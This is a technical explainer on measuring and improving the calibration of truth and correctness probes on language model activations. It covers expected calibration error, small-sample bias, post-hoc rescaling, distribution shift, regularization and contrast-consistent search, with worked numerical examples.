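# Calibration of truth and correctness probes on language model activations under distribution shift

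## What probes score and how calibration is measured

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it turns input text into output text. The language model itself is not changed during this training. Truth probes are trained to separate true statements from false ones, and correctness probes to predict whether the model's own answer is right. Researchers study both because language models state falsehoods as fluently as facts, and running a probe takes very little work compared with checking the facts by hand.

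A truth or correctness probe returns a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as a probability only if the probe is calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the usual example in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*: out of 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. A probe may be calibrated on data that resemble its training data but not when the topic, language or question format changes. Any such difference between the data a probe was trained on and the data it is used on is a distribution shift.

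Calibration is needed to weigh a chance of success against a cost, but not to sort answers from most to least doubtful. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (Paganelli, Civelli et al., 2026) uses probe scores to decide which of eight language model configurations should handle a maths problem. The router picks the configuration with the highest value of predicted chance of success minus λ times the cost, where λ sets how much cost matters. If the scores for one configuration are 0.2 too high, the router will send it problems it fails to solve, however well those scores rank the problems for that configuration.

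### From activations to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back in. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes the process this way. The running sum is usually called the residual stream. After every layer, each token has one vector, and any of these vectors can serve as the activation h. In the three models that *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) covers, h has 4,096 or 2,880 entries.

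The builder of a probe has to choose which layer and token position to read, and builders choose differently. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) read layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B at the punctuation mark that ends the statement. They had found that swapping activations around this position between a true and a false prompt changed the model's true-or-false answer. When they read the last word of the statement instead, the main variation in the activations sometimes followed the word itself, so sentences ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. Li and colleagues train a separate probe on each attention head, a component within a layer that moves information between token positions. Their best head in LLaMA-7B reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out data, while many others stayed near chance. Paganelli and colleagues read the final token of the prompt, before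 the model has written anything.

Given h, a linear probe computes a weighted sum and squashes it. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) gives the standard form:

score = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a single number, the bias. The sum z = w·h + b is the logit, the log-odds of the score. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of 4 gives 0.98.

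Now double w and b. Every logit doubles, the order of the items stays exactly as it was, and a score of 0.80 turns into 0.94. The direction of w decides how the probe ranks statements. The length of w, together with b, decides what probabilities it attaches to them. Training can get the direction right and the scale wrong, and most of what goes wrong with calibration starts there. (Some probes depart from the formula. Paganelli and colleagues, for instance, fit a linear regression straight to success rates and clip the output to the range from 0 to 1.)

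The choice of layer also matters for the scale, because a probe that ranks answers well is not necessarily well calibrated. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge passes from training data into model behaviour, keeps the layer where the probe ranks answers best. Paganelli and colleagues want probabilities, so they choose the layer by a measure of probability error.

### Truth and correctness are different targets

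For a truth probe, someone writes statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", labels them true or false according to the facts, and runs them through the model. Marks and Tegmark use "truth" to mean only the factuality of a statement, which they distinguish from correct question-answering. For a correctness probe, the model answers a question and someone grades the answer to produce the label.

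This difference determines where the base rate, the fraction of items that are true or correct, comes from. In a truth dataset, the builder chooses it. Li and colleagues use TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that target common misconceptions, with an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, so about 44% of their 5,918 question-answer pairs are true. If TruthfulQA had two false answers per question instead, about 62% would be true, even though the model and the facts would be the same.

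The base rate in a correctness dataset is the model's accuracy, not a proportion that someone chose. Paganelli and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B the same maths problems in ten languages, and its success rate ranged from 71.6% in English to 14.5% in Swahili, so the base rate for a probe on this model changes with the language.

Some datasets fall in between. *LUMOS* trains its correctness probe on one right and one wrong answer per question, taking the wrong one from the model's own output when the model produced one. The base rate is therefore 50%, whatever the model's accuracy. Scores from such a probe fit a setting in which half of all answers are right, and they need correcting when that share is different.

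The correctness label can be 0 or 1, or it can be a frequency. A model that samples its words at random may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Paganelli and colleagues therefore draw five answers to each problem and train on the fraction correct, while *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses either binary labels or the fraction correct over 50 samples. With frequency labels, a score of 0.6 can describe a single problem that the model solves three times out of five, whereas with true/false statements it can only describe a group of statements, 60% of which are true.

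Confidence can also come from the model's output, and probes have to compete with three measures of that kind:

- *Token probability* is the probability the model assigned to the words of its own answer, often in logarithmic form, as in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026).
- *P(True)* is the probability the model gives to "yes" or "true" when someone asks whether a proposed answer is correct.
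- *Verbalized confidence* is a number or phrase the model writes down on request; Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, ask for a value between 0 and 1.

Papers don't always use these labels as defined. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* uses the name P(True) for the prompt "Are you able to answer the question correctly?", which concerns the question rather than a particular answer.

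### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A probe is calibrated if, for every value p, the chance that an item is true given a score of p equals p. Finite datasets don't have many items with exactly the same score, so testers group nearby scores into bins. A reliability diagram plots the fraction of true or correct items in each bin against the bin's mean score. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high, and points above it mean they are too low. Guo and colleagues point out that the basic diagram does not show how many items each bin contains, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few items.

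The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |acc_m − conf_m|

The sum runs over the bins. n_m is the number of items in bin m, n is the total number of items, acc_m is the fraction of items in bin m that are true or correct, and conf_m is the mean score of all items in bin m. Here is an invented example in which a correctness probe scores 50 answers, grouped into five bins.

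| Score range | Answers | Mean score | Correct | Fraction correct | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 10 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 5 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 5 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 10 | 0.70 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 20 | 0.95 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.080 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.16. Half of that comes from the top bin, where a quarter of the answers are wrong despite a mean score of 0.95. The probe is overconfident at both ends, with low scores that are too low and high scores that are too high. Its scores are also too high on average, with a mean of 0.62 when 26 of the 50 answers (52%) are correct. The ECE is always at least as large as this difference between mean score and base rate (0.10 here), because gaps with opposite signs cancel in the means but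 not in the ECE.

Many papers on image classifiers compute ECE on the confidence in the predicted class. For a truth probe, this would turn a score of 0.2 into a confidence of 0.8 in "false", and it can completely hide a uniform bias towards "true", the kind of error a changed base rate tends to produce. Suppose half of all statements get a score of 0.2, and 10% of those are true, while the other half get 0.8, and 70% of those are true. Every score is too high by 0.1, so the ECE as defined above is 0.10. If ECE is computed on the predicted class instead, every verdict has a confidence of 0.8. The "false" verdicts are right 90% of the time and the "true" verdicts 70% of the time, which averages to 80%, so the ECE is zero. ECE below always refers to the score for "true" or "correct".

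### What ranking measures leave out

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random ranking, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC for the table above is 0.73 if we treat all scores within a bin as equal.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can have a perfect AUROC and a very poor ECE. For example, if a probe scores five true statements at 0.55 and five false ones at 0.45, its AUROC is 1 and its ECE is 0.45. If it instead scores the true ones at 0.95 and the false ones at 0.75, its AUROC is still 1 and its ECE is 0.40, but a threshold of 0.5 classifies every false statement as true.

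Milder versions occur in real data. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes on medical statements across 16 combinations of language model and register (the style of language). The probes ranked correct statements above incorrect ones well, but their mean ECE was 0.341. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe and the model's verbalized confidence had almost the same AUROC on forecasting questions (0.756 and 0.758), but the probe's ECE was less than half as large (0.044 versus 0.093).

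A probe can also have an ECE of zero and be useless, if it ignores its input and always returns the base rate. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of calibration methods, notes that the easiest way to calibrate any classifier is to throw its information away. Paganelli and colleagues compare the cases using an imaginary test in which half the problems are easy (75% of answers are right) and half are hard (25%).

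| Probe | Score on easy | Score on hard | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.250 |
| Overconfident | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| Well specified | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.188 |

The last column is the Brier score, the mean of (score − outcome)² with outcomes coded as 0 or 1. Lower is better. It is a proper score, so a forecaster minimises it on average by reporting the true probability. It is the sum of calibration error, which is the weighted mean of the squared gaps, and refinement, which is the error that would remain after perfect recalibration. For the 50 answers in the earlier table, again with equal scores within each bin, the Brier score is 0.233, of which 0.028 is calibration error and 0.205 is refinement. A constant score of 0.52 would give 0.250, so the overconfident probe beats it by only 0.017. Perfect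 recalibration would increase that lead to 0.045.

Berta and colleagues use the split to decide how to compare calibration methods. A map that acts only on the scores cannot add information, so it cannot improve refinement. If the Brier score falls after recalibration, calibration must have improved. The Brier score also includes any loss from useful distinctions that the map destroys, whereas the ECE can be excellent despite that loss. This argument holds for one probe before and after recalibration. Between different probes or datasets, a lower Brier score can come from better calibration or better refinement, and it also depends on the base rate. For example, Qwen3-4B solves 14.5% of the Swahili problems, so a constant score of 0.145 already gives a Brier score of 0.124.

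### Small test sets inflate ECE

An ECE from a small test set overstates the error, sometimes badly. Suppose a probe is perfectly calibrated and a tester collects 100 items with scores spread evenly over ten equal-width bins: ten items at 0.05, ten at 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. In the bin at 0.45, each item has a 45% chance of being true. Ten items cannot contain four and a half true ones, so the gap is at least 0.05, and chance usually makes it bigger. The number of true items follows a binomial distribution, which gives an expected gap of 0.129 for this bin. The expected gap is smaller towards the ends:

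| Score in bin | 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.15 or 0.85 | 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.35 or 0.65 | 0.45 or 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gap, ten items | 0.060 | 0.094 | 0.113 | 0.124 | 0.129 |

The average is 0.104, so even a perfectly calibrated probe would average an ECE of about 0.10 on this test from chance alone. Binned error is never negative, so random deviations in either direction can only add to it, and the bias grows as the true error shrinks (*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, 2020).

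For a perfectly calibrated probe, the observed fraction of positives in a bin of k items with score p is roughly normal, with mean p and variance p(1 − p)/k. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) also uses this approximation. The expected gap between the observed fraction and p is then √(2p(1 − p)/(πk)). Averaging over evenly spread scores gives a rule of thumb for the lowest error to expect, about 0.31 × √(B/N) for B bins and N items. With ten bins, this floor is 0.10 for 100 items, 0.03 for 1,000 and 0.01 for 10,000. With 15 bins and 100 items it is 0.12, so two papers that test the same probe with different numbers of bins will report different errors.

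The forecasting comparison above used 3,020 sampled answers and ten bins, so the rule gives a floor near 0.02 if the scores spread evenly and the samples are independent. The difference between 0.044 and 0.093 is too large for this bias to explain. Paganelli and colleagues test on 450 problems per language with five answers each, which gives a floor between 0.02 and 0.05, depending on how far five answers to one problem count as independent evidence. Their Qwen3-4B probes trained and tested in the same language have a mean ECE of 0.031, which could be entirely noise. The English-trained probe has an ECE of 0.125 on the nine other languages, which is more than noise can explain.

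The floor also depends on where the scores lie. If 50 of the 100 items score 0.05 and the other 50 score 0.95, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated probe drops from 0.10 to about 0.025, because outcomes vary less when their probabilities are near 0 or 1 and the items are split among fewer bins. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives a related result, that the bias of a squared version of ECE shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. Two equally well calibrated probes can therefore get different ECEs on the same small test because one gives more extreme scores.

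Binning can overstate calibration error when bins are narrow, but it can also hide error when they are wide. Suppose the bin from 0.6 to 0.8 holds equal numbers of items scored 0.62 and 0.78, and the items at 0.62 are true 78% of the time while those at 0.78 are true 62% of the time. The mean score and the observed fraction are both 0.70, so the measured gap is zero even though every score is off by 0.16. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) states the general result that the calibration error after averaging within bins is less than or equal to the true error.

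*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proves that no unbiased estimator of calibration error exists, even in the simplest setting. It proposes measuring how much recalibration improves predictions on held-out data, which gives an estimate that is too low on average. For most work on probes, an easier precaution is to draw simulated labels from the probe's own scores many times, compute the ECE each time, and check whether the real ECE is unusually high by comparison.

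### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

If a probe's scores rank items well and only their scale is wrong, a simple map from old scores to new ones may be enough to calibrate them. Post-hoc calibration fits such a map on held-out labelled data without changing the probe.

*Temperature scaling* divides every logit z by the same positive number T, so the new score is σ(z/T). Scores move towards 0.5 when T is above 1 and away from it when T is below 1, but a score of exactly 0.5 stays the same. *Platt scaling* changes the score to σ(az + c), with the slope a and intercept c chosen to make the held-out labels as likely as possible.

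A probe whose scores are all too high needs the intercept, as the two perfect rankings from earlier show. If true statements score 0.55 and false ones 0.45, a small T fixes the calibration by pushing the scores towards 1 and 0. If true statements score 0.95 and false ones 0.75, no temperature can fix it, because 0.75 stays above 0.5 for every T. Platt scaling can, because it can shift both logits down before scaling them up.

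*Isotonic regression* fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error against the labels, without assuming a formula. On the 50-answer table, it would replace the scores 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.95 with the observed fractions 0.20, 0.40, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.75. The ECE on those 50 answers would fall to zero, but this is very weak evidence of calibration because the function was fitted to the same answers. Its flexibility can hurt calibration when labels are few. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Platt scaling cut the mean ECE from 0.341 to 0.135, while isotonic regression cut it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted.

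Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope preserve the order of the scores, so they don't change the AUROC. Isotonic regression can merge neighbouring scores into ties. Across the binary tasks in *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues found that smooth logistic maps, including Platt scaling on logits, did best on average, while methods based on bins scored well on ECE but often worsened the Brier score. Those tasks use tabular data and images, so the ranking may not carry over to probes on language models. All of these methods assume, as Guo and colleagues state, that the held-out data come from the same distribution as the data in use.

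### Kinds of shift

Calibration error is defined relative to a particular distribution of items. The same probe can be calibrated on one dataset and miscalibrated on another, and how it fails depends on how the datasets differ.

*Label shift* changes the base rate but not the distribution of activations within the true items or within the false items. Popordanoska and colleagues compare it to a disease outbreak, in which more patients have flu but flu causes the same symptoms. For a truth probe, this happens when a new dataset contains a higher proportion of false statements of the same kind. The AUROC stays the same because it compares true items with false ones regardless of how many there are of each, but the correct probability for a given activation changes. Label shift rarely occurs alone for correctness probes. Qwen3-4B's fall from 71.6% to 14.5% is a change in base rate, but the Swahili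 text presumably also changes the activations.

*Covariate shift* changes which inputs occur but not the probability that a statement is true given its activation. A probe that returned exactly this probability would stay calibrated. Real probes reduce thousands of numbers to one score, so they give the same score to statements with different probabilities of being true. For example, a probe might give a score of 0.7 to equal numbers of geography statements, 90% of them true, and medical statements, 50% of them true. The score is calibrated because 70% of these statements are true overall. In a new dataset where 90% of the statements scored 0.7 are medical, only 54% of the statements with that score are true, even though the percentage of true statements within each topic is the same.

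The most damaging case is a change in the relation between activations and truth, often called concept shift. Marks and Tegmark found an example in LLaMA-2-13B using statements of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". When they plotted the directions of greatest variation in the activations, true and false statements separated along the same axis for both forms, but with opposite orientation. A probe that follows this axis on "larger than" statements will give its highest scores to false "smaller than" statements, and its AUROC on them will drop below 0.5. Neither temperature scaling nor a Platt map with a positive slope can fix this, because neither changes the order of the scores. The plots show only the directions of greatest variation, so another direction might still work for both forms. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the two forms separated along a common direction,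 so the same change of wording might do little harm to a probe on that model.

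## How regularization, probe type and training loss set the sharpness of scores

A linear probe on an activation with 4,096 entries has 4,097 parameters, including the bias, and builders often fit them to a few hundred statements. Such a probe can almost always separate the training labels perfectly. Requiring a logit of 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one gives one linear equation per statement, so 400 statements give 400 equations in 4,097 unknowns. These equations have a solution whenever the 400 activation vectors are linearly independent, even if the labels are assigned by coin toss.

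Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, has no best solution once the labels are separable. It minimises the log loss, which for one statement is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the logit with its sign reversed for false statements. The loss is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. If all the margins are positive, multiplying every weight by a number above 1 lowers the loss on every statement, so the loss can approach zero but never reach it. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, note that gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit in this case, and that the classifier ends up close to a step function, with nearly all its scores at 0 or 1. In practice the optimiser stops at some point, so the sharpness of the scores, meaning how close they lie to 0 and 1, depends on the stopping rule as much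 as on the data.

Making a probe's weight vector longer, and scaling the bias to match, moves its scores closer to 0 or 1 without changing their order. For example, three new statements with logits of −0.5, 0.2 and 1 have scores of 0.38, 0.55 and 0.73. If we multiply the weights and bias by 5, the scores become 0.08, 0.73 and 0.993. If 73% of statements like the third are true, the original probe is calibrated on them, and the scaled probe's score is 0.26 too high. The scaling raises the average log loss on these statements from 0.58 to 1.35 but does not change the probe's AUROC.

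### Overconfidence when data are plentiful

Having more examples than dimensions reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. Bai and colleagues study the most favourable case for logistic regression, in which the labels follow a logistic model and the inputs are normally distributed. They let the number of examples n and the number of dimensions d grow together at a fixed ratio, a setting in which Sur and Candès had worked out how unregularized logistic regression behaves in 2019. When d/n is small but not zero, the fitted classifier is overconfident at every score between 0.5 and 1 (and, by symmetry, below 0.5). The overconfidence is roughly proportional to d/n, so doubling the number of examples roughly halves it. It is clearly visible in the reliability diagram for a simulation with 2,000 examples and 100 dimensions.

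Their proof gives a formula for what a score is worth. Let w* be the true weights, ŵ the fitted ones and θ the angle between them. Among new items with score p, the fraction that are positive is

E[ σ( (‖w*‖ / ‖ŵ‖) · cos θ · logit(p) + ‖w*‖ · sin θ · Z ) ]

where Z is a standard normal variable and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The first term is the part of the fitted logit that carries over to the true one, and the second is everything the probe misses because it points in a slightly wrong direction.

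Suppose the true weights have length 2 and the probe is off by 37 degrees, so that cos θ = 0.8. If the fitted weights also have length 2, only 80% of items scored 0.90 are positive. If they have length 3, only 71% are. For 90% of them to be positive, the fitted weights would need a length of about 1.3. A probe with an imperfect direction therefore needs weights shorter than the true weights, but unregularized fitting tends to make them longer.

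The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs, which real activations are not, and it does not cover a probe with 4,096 dimensions and 400 examples, where the weights diverge. Bai and colleagues also construct a model, with a different function in place of σ, for which the fitted classifier is underconfident at some scores, so overconfidence is not universal. For the logistic probes that most researchers train, though, both the theory and the separability argument imply overconfidence.

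### The strength of the L2 penalty

The standard remedy is to add a penalty on the squared length of the weights, so that the fit minimises

Σ log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2) · ‖w‖²

As the weights get longer, the penalty eventually outweighs the reduction in log loss, so the solution is finite even when the classes are separable. Many software packages take C as a parameter instead of the penalty strength λ. C is the inverse of λ, so a small C means a strong penalty.

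An invented one-dimensional example shows how λ affects the scores. Half of the 200 training statements are true, and the activation is +1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. On new data, where the activation is less reliable, 90% of the statements at +1 are true, as are 10% of those at −1.

| λ | Fitted weight | Score at +1 | AUROC on new data | ECE on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
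| 0.1 | 5.83 | 0.997 | 0.90 | 0.097 |
| 1 | 3.91 | 0.980 | 0.90 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 2.13 | 0.894 | 0.90 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.663 | 0.90 | 0.237 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.524 | 0.90 | 0.376 |

A weak penalty makes the scores too extreme, while a very strong one makes the probe badly underconfident, with scores of 0.52 for statements of which 90% are true. AUROC gives no reason to prefer the λ in one row over another.

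With thousands of dimensions, the penalty also changes the direction of the weights, so AUROC varies with λ. But ECE also depends on the length of the weights, so the λ that gives the best AUROC may not give the best ECE. Bai and colleagues remark, without proof, that an L2 penalty generally reduces calibration error as long as it shortens the weights without worsening their direction too much, and that the best penalty strengths for accuracy and for calibration may differ.

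The clearest experiment on penalty strength comes from a related task, predicting whether a response contains claims that its source passages do not support. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) trains logistic regression probes for this task on 15,090 labelled responses, using activations with 2,048 to 5,120 dimensions from models that read the responses but did not write them. With C at its default of 1, the probe on the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data, but the four probes scored only 0.786 to 0.851 on test data. A probe can therefore nearly separate its training data even with about three times as many examples as dimensions.

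They then chose among 11 penalty strengths using only the training data, which raised the test AUROC to between 0.886 and 0.900. Compressing the activations to 512 principal components (the directions of greatest variation) at the default C did almost as well, at 0.879 to 0.894. Compression also limits a probe's capacity. For the largest model, it cuts d/n from 0.34 to 0.03, which should also reduce overconfidence according to the theory above.

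The sweep reports only AUROC, so we don't know whether it did. Rathmayr and colleagues report ECE only for the compressed probes, where it is between 0.073 and 0.088 on 2,700 test responses, well above the 0.02 or so expected by chance with ten bins. The only evidence of how the tuned penalty affected the scores is indirect. When they averaged the tuned probe's scores with those of a second detector, AUROC rose very slightly, but for the largest model F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) at a threshold of 0.5 fell by 0.011. They note that this would be expected if the stronger penalty pulls probabilities towards 0.5.

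The evidence on correctness probes has the same gap. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* fits ridge regression, a linear regression with an L2 penalty, and chooses the penalty strength that performs best on validation data. The probe's output correlates with the model's success rate at 0.80, but stretching or shifting the scores changes neither correlation nor AUROC. The paper applies isotonic regression to the outputs before using them, and it reports ECE only for the model's verbalized confidence after an intervention, not for the probe.

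A λ that works well in one paper may work poorly in another. If the activation entries have larger values, smaller weights can produce the same logits, so the same penalty has less effect. Rathmayr and colleagues rescale every entry to unit variance first, because otherwise the penalty would barely affect the entries that vary most.

### What different probes return

Logistic regression scores are the easiest to justify as probabilities. At the solution, the derivative of the log loss with respect to the bias is zero, so the average score on the training data equals the base rate, which is the fraction of true statements. This also holds with an L2 penalty, provided the penalty leaves out the bias. The errors of a logistic probe with an ordinary fit are mostly in how widely the scores spread around that average. A strong penalty shrinks the scores towards the base rate, which was 0.5 in the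 table above.

A *difference-of-means* probe, which Marks and Tegmark call a mass-mean probe, requires no optimisation. Its direction is the mean activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones. The weights can't diverge, but the projection onto this direction has no natural probability scale. Doubling all the activations quadruples the projection without changing the information in them.

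The correct scale is easy to work out when the activations of true and false statements are both normally distributed with variance s² in every direction and no correlations, and the two classes are equally common. The log-odds are then the projection, measured from the midpoint between the two means, divided by s². With a variance of 4, a projection of 8 gives a logit of 2, so the score should be 0.88, but applying σ directly to the projection would give 0.9997. With a variance of 0.25, a projection of 0.5 should also score 0.88, but σ would give 0.62. The same method can therefore produce overconfident scores on one layer and underconfident scores on another.

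Platt scaling can supply the missing scale, but it must be fitted to statements that were not used to compute the means. Each training statement contributes to the mean of its own class. With 200 statements per class and 4,096 uncorrelated entries of variance 1, that contribution alone moves the statement's score about 20 units (4,096/200) towards its own class. Correlations between the entries of real activations make the effect smaller, but a scale fitted to the training statements would still give far too confident probabilities.

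A *support vector machine* returns a signed distance from the boundary, up to a constant factor. It minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), where m is the margin, together with an L2 penalty. The hinge loss is zero for every margin above 1, so it doesn't drive the weights to keep growing, but it also discards information needed to estimate probabilities. If 70% of a group of statements with the same activation are true, their average hinge loss for a logit z between −1 and 1 is 0.7(1 − z) + 0.3(1 + z) = 1 − 0.4z, which is lowest at z = 1. If 90% are true, the average is 1 − 0.8z, which is also lowest at z = 1. Applying σ to that output gives 0.73 for both groups. In practice, the penalty and the limits of a linear boundary spread the outputs out, and a fitted map can turn them into usable probabilities. John Platt designed Platt scaling for this purpose.

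Small neural networks can separate every training set that a linear probe can, and some that it can't, so limiting the sharpness of their scores is even more important. PING, short for "Probing internal states of Generative models", is the best-known attempt to use such probes for both prediction and calibration. According to the abstract of *Probing Hidden States for Calibrated, Alignment-Resistant Predictions in LLMs*, PING matches or exceeds the accuracy of the model's generated answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and on the medical test MedMCQA, while reducing ECE by up to 96%. PING also recovered 87% of the lost MedMCQA performance of a model whose developers had trained it to withhold medical information, and whose own answers scored zero.

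The 96% reduction is a best case, and it is relative, so it could mean a fall from 0.50 to 0.02 or from 0.05 to 0.002. The comparison is with generated answers, so it doesn't show that PING is better calibrated than a well-regularized linear probe. The prediction task also differs slightly. In the worked example in Tatonetti Lab's *Pingkit*, the software for PING, the network gives each of four answer letters a probability of being right, whereas a truth probe scores one statement at a time.

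Pingkit's documented training recipe has no calibration term. By default it minimises cross-entropy (the log loss for any number of classes) and stops when the AUROC on validation data no longer improves. Limits on the network's capacity keep the scores from becoming too extreme. During training, dropout switches off a random 30% of the network's hidden units at each step, and the software sizes the first layer to give the network about five parameters per training example, with a minimum of 16 units. On an activation with 4,096 entries, 16 units need more than 65,000 weights, so with 5,000 examples the network exceeds its target of 25,000 parameters, and any further restraint on the scores has to come from dropout and early stopping.

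### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, trains a probe without any labels. It takes a question and forms two statements from it, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". If their scores are q₁ and q₂, the loss for the pair is

(q₁ + q₂ − 1)² + min(q₁, q₂)²

*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes the first term as a measure of incoherence, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The second term is meant to make the probe decisive. Without it, a probe could reach zero loss by scoring everything 0.5.

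The second term is poorly suited to calibration. It adds 0.25 to the loss for a pair scored 0.5 and 0.5, 0.04 for a pair scored 0.8 and 0.2, and nothing for a pair scored 1 and 0, even if the false statement got the 1. So the loss is lowest at full confidence even when the activations support only 80% confidence. Unlike the Brier score, this loss is not proper. Hess and Levine suggest other versions of the first term that penalize inconsistency more near 0 and 1, but coherent scores can still be miscalibrated, because 0.9 and 0.1 add up to 1 no matter how often the first statement is true.

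In *Calibrated Contrast-Consistent Search*, a Stanford student project, Tao, McCann and Calero Forero trained CCS probes on DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, using IMDB film reviews and yes/no questions from BoolQ. With the full loss, most scores lay near 0 or 1. When they removed the loss's second term, the scores clustered around 0.5. They measured calibration with reliability diagrams and the Brier score, but not ECE.

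| Probe | IMDB accuracy | IMDB Brier score | BoolQ accuracy | BoolQ Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.930 | 0.055 | 0.805 | 0.139 |
| CCS | 0.861 | 0.107 | 0.658 | 0.259 |
| CCS, then Platt scaling | 0.873 | 0.089 | 0.686 | 0.198 |
| CCS, then isotonic regression | 0.721 | 0.155 | 0.662 | 0.225 |
| CCS with dropout, without the second term | 0.874 | 0.093 | 0.654 | 0.247 |

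On BoolQ, the CCS probe classified 66% of the statements correctly, but its Brier score was 0.259, worse than the 0.25 from scoring every statement 0.5. Its extreme scores hurt its Brier score more than its ranking helped. Platt scaling lowered the Brier score to 0.198, so much of the excess error came from the scale of the scores. Logistic regression still did much better on both datasets, but it had labels and was more accurate, so its lead reflects both better ranking and better calibration.

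Isotonic regression lowered accuracy on IMDB by 14 points. Tao and colleagues suspect that overfitting and the curved shape of the reliability diagram caused the drop. Another possible cause is that the CCS loss doesn't change when q₁ and q₂ are swapped, so training can end with high scores for false statements just as easily as for true ones. Platt scaling can reverse such a probe's scores by fitting a negative slope, but isotonic regression can't because it fits a non-decreasing step function.

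### Class weights and the bias

When one class is rare, builders often give its examples more weight in the loss. This changes the probabilities in a predictable way. Suppose a group of items has a true probability p, and each positive example counts a times as much as a negative one. The score s that minimises the weighted log loss is

s = ap / (ap + 1 − p)

The odds are too high by a factor of *a*, so the logit is too high by log *a*. Ideally, this changes only the bias and leaves the direction of the weights and the ranking unchanged.

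The common "balanced" setting chooses the positive-class weight a so that both classes carry equal total weight. For the Swahili maths problems, of which Qwen3-4B solves 14.5%, a would be 0.855/0.145 = 5.9. A problem with an average chance of success would then score 0.5 instead of 0.145, and a problem with a 50% chance would score 0.855. Subtracting log 5.9, or 1.77, from the bias would correct the scores if the logistic model were correct and the data plentiful. With a regularization penalty and limited data, this correction is only approximate, so Platt scaling on unweighted held-out data is safer.

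Rathmayr and colleagues use balanced class weights, which may explain part of their ECE of 0.073 to 0.088. In their test set, 34.9% of responses contain unsupported claims. If the training set has a similar share, the weights add about 0.62 to every logit, which raises a score of 0.10 to 0.17, 0.35 to 0.50 and 0.90 to 0.94. Errors of that size could account for much of the measured ECE, but this is a guess because they did not compare weighted with unweighted fits. The weights would also explain why their stronger penalty pulls scores towards 0.5 rather than 0.35, since balancing makes 0.5 the effective base rate.

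### Losses chosen for calibration

Some researchers train probes with the Brier score instead of the log loss, including linear probes on language models that judge other models' answers. Both losses are proper, so they lead to the same probabilities given unlimited data and a probe that can represent the true probabilities, but they treat confident mistakes differently. For a false statement with a score of 0.993, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is 0.993 for the log loss and 0.013 for the Brier score, about 75 times smaller. A single mislabelled statement therefore distorts a Brier-trained probe much less, but training is also slow to correct a probe that is badly wrong.

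Switching to the Brier loss does not stop the weights from growing, because on separable data this loss also falls towards zero as the weights increase. A probe that correctly scores every training statement as 0 or 1 has a training loss of 0. If 20% of its 1s and 20% of its 0s on new data are wrong, its Brier score there is 0.20, of which 0.04 is calibration error and 0.16 is refinement.

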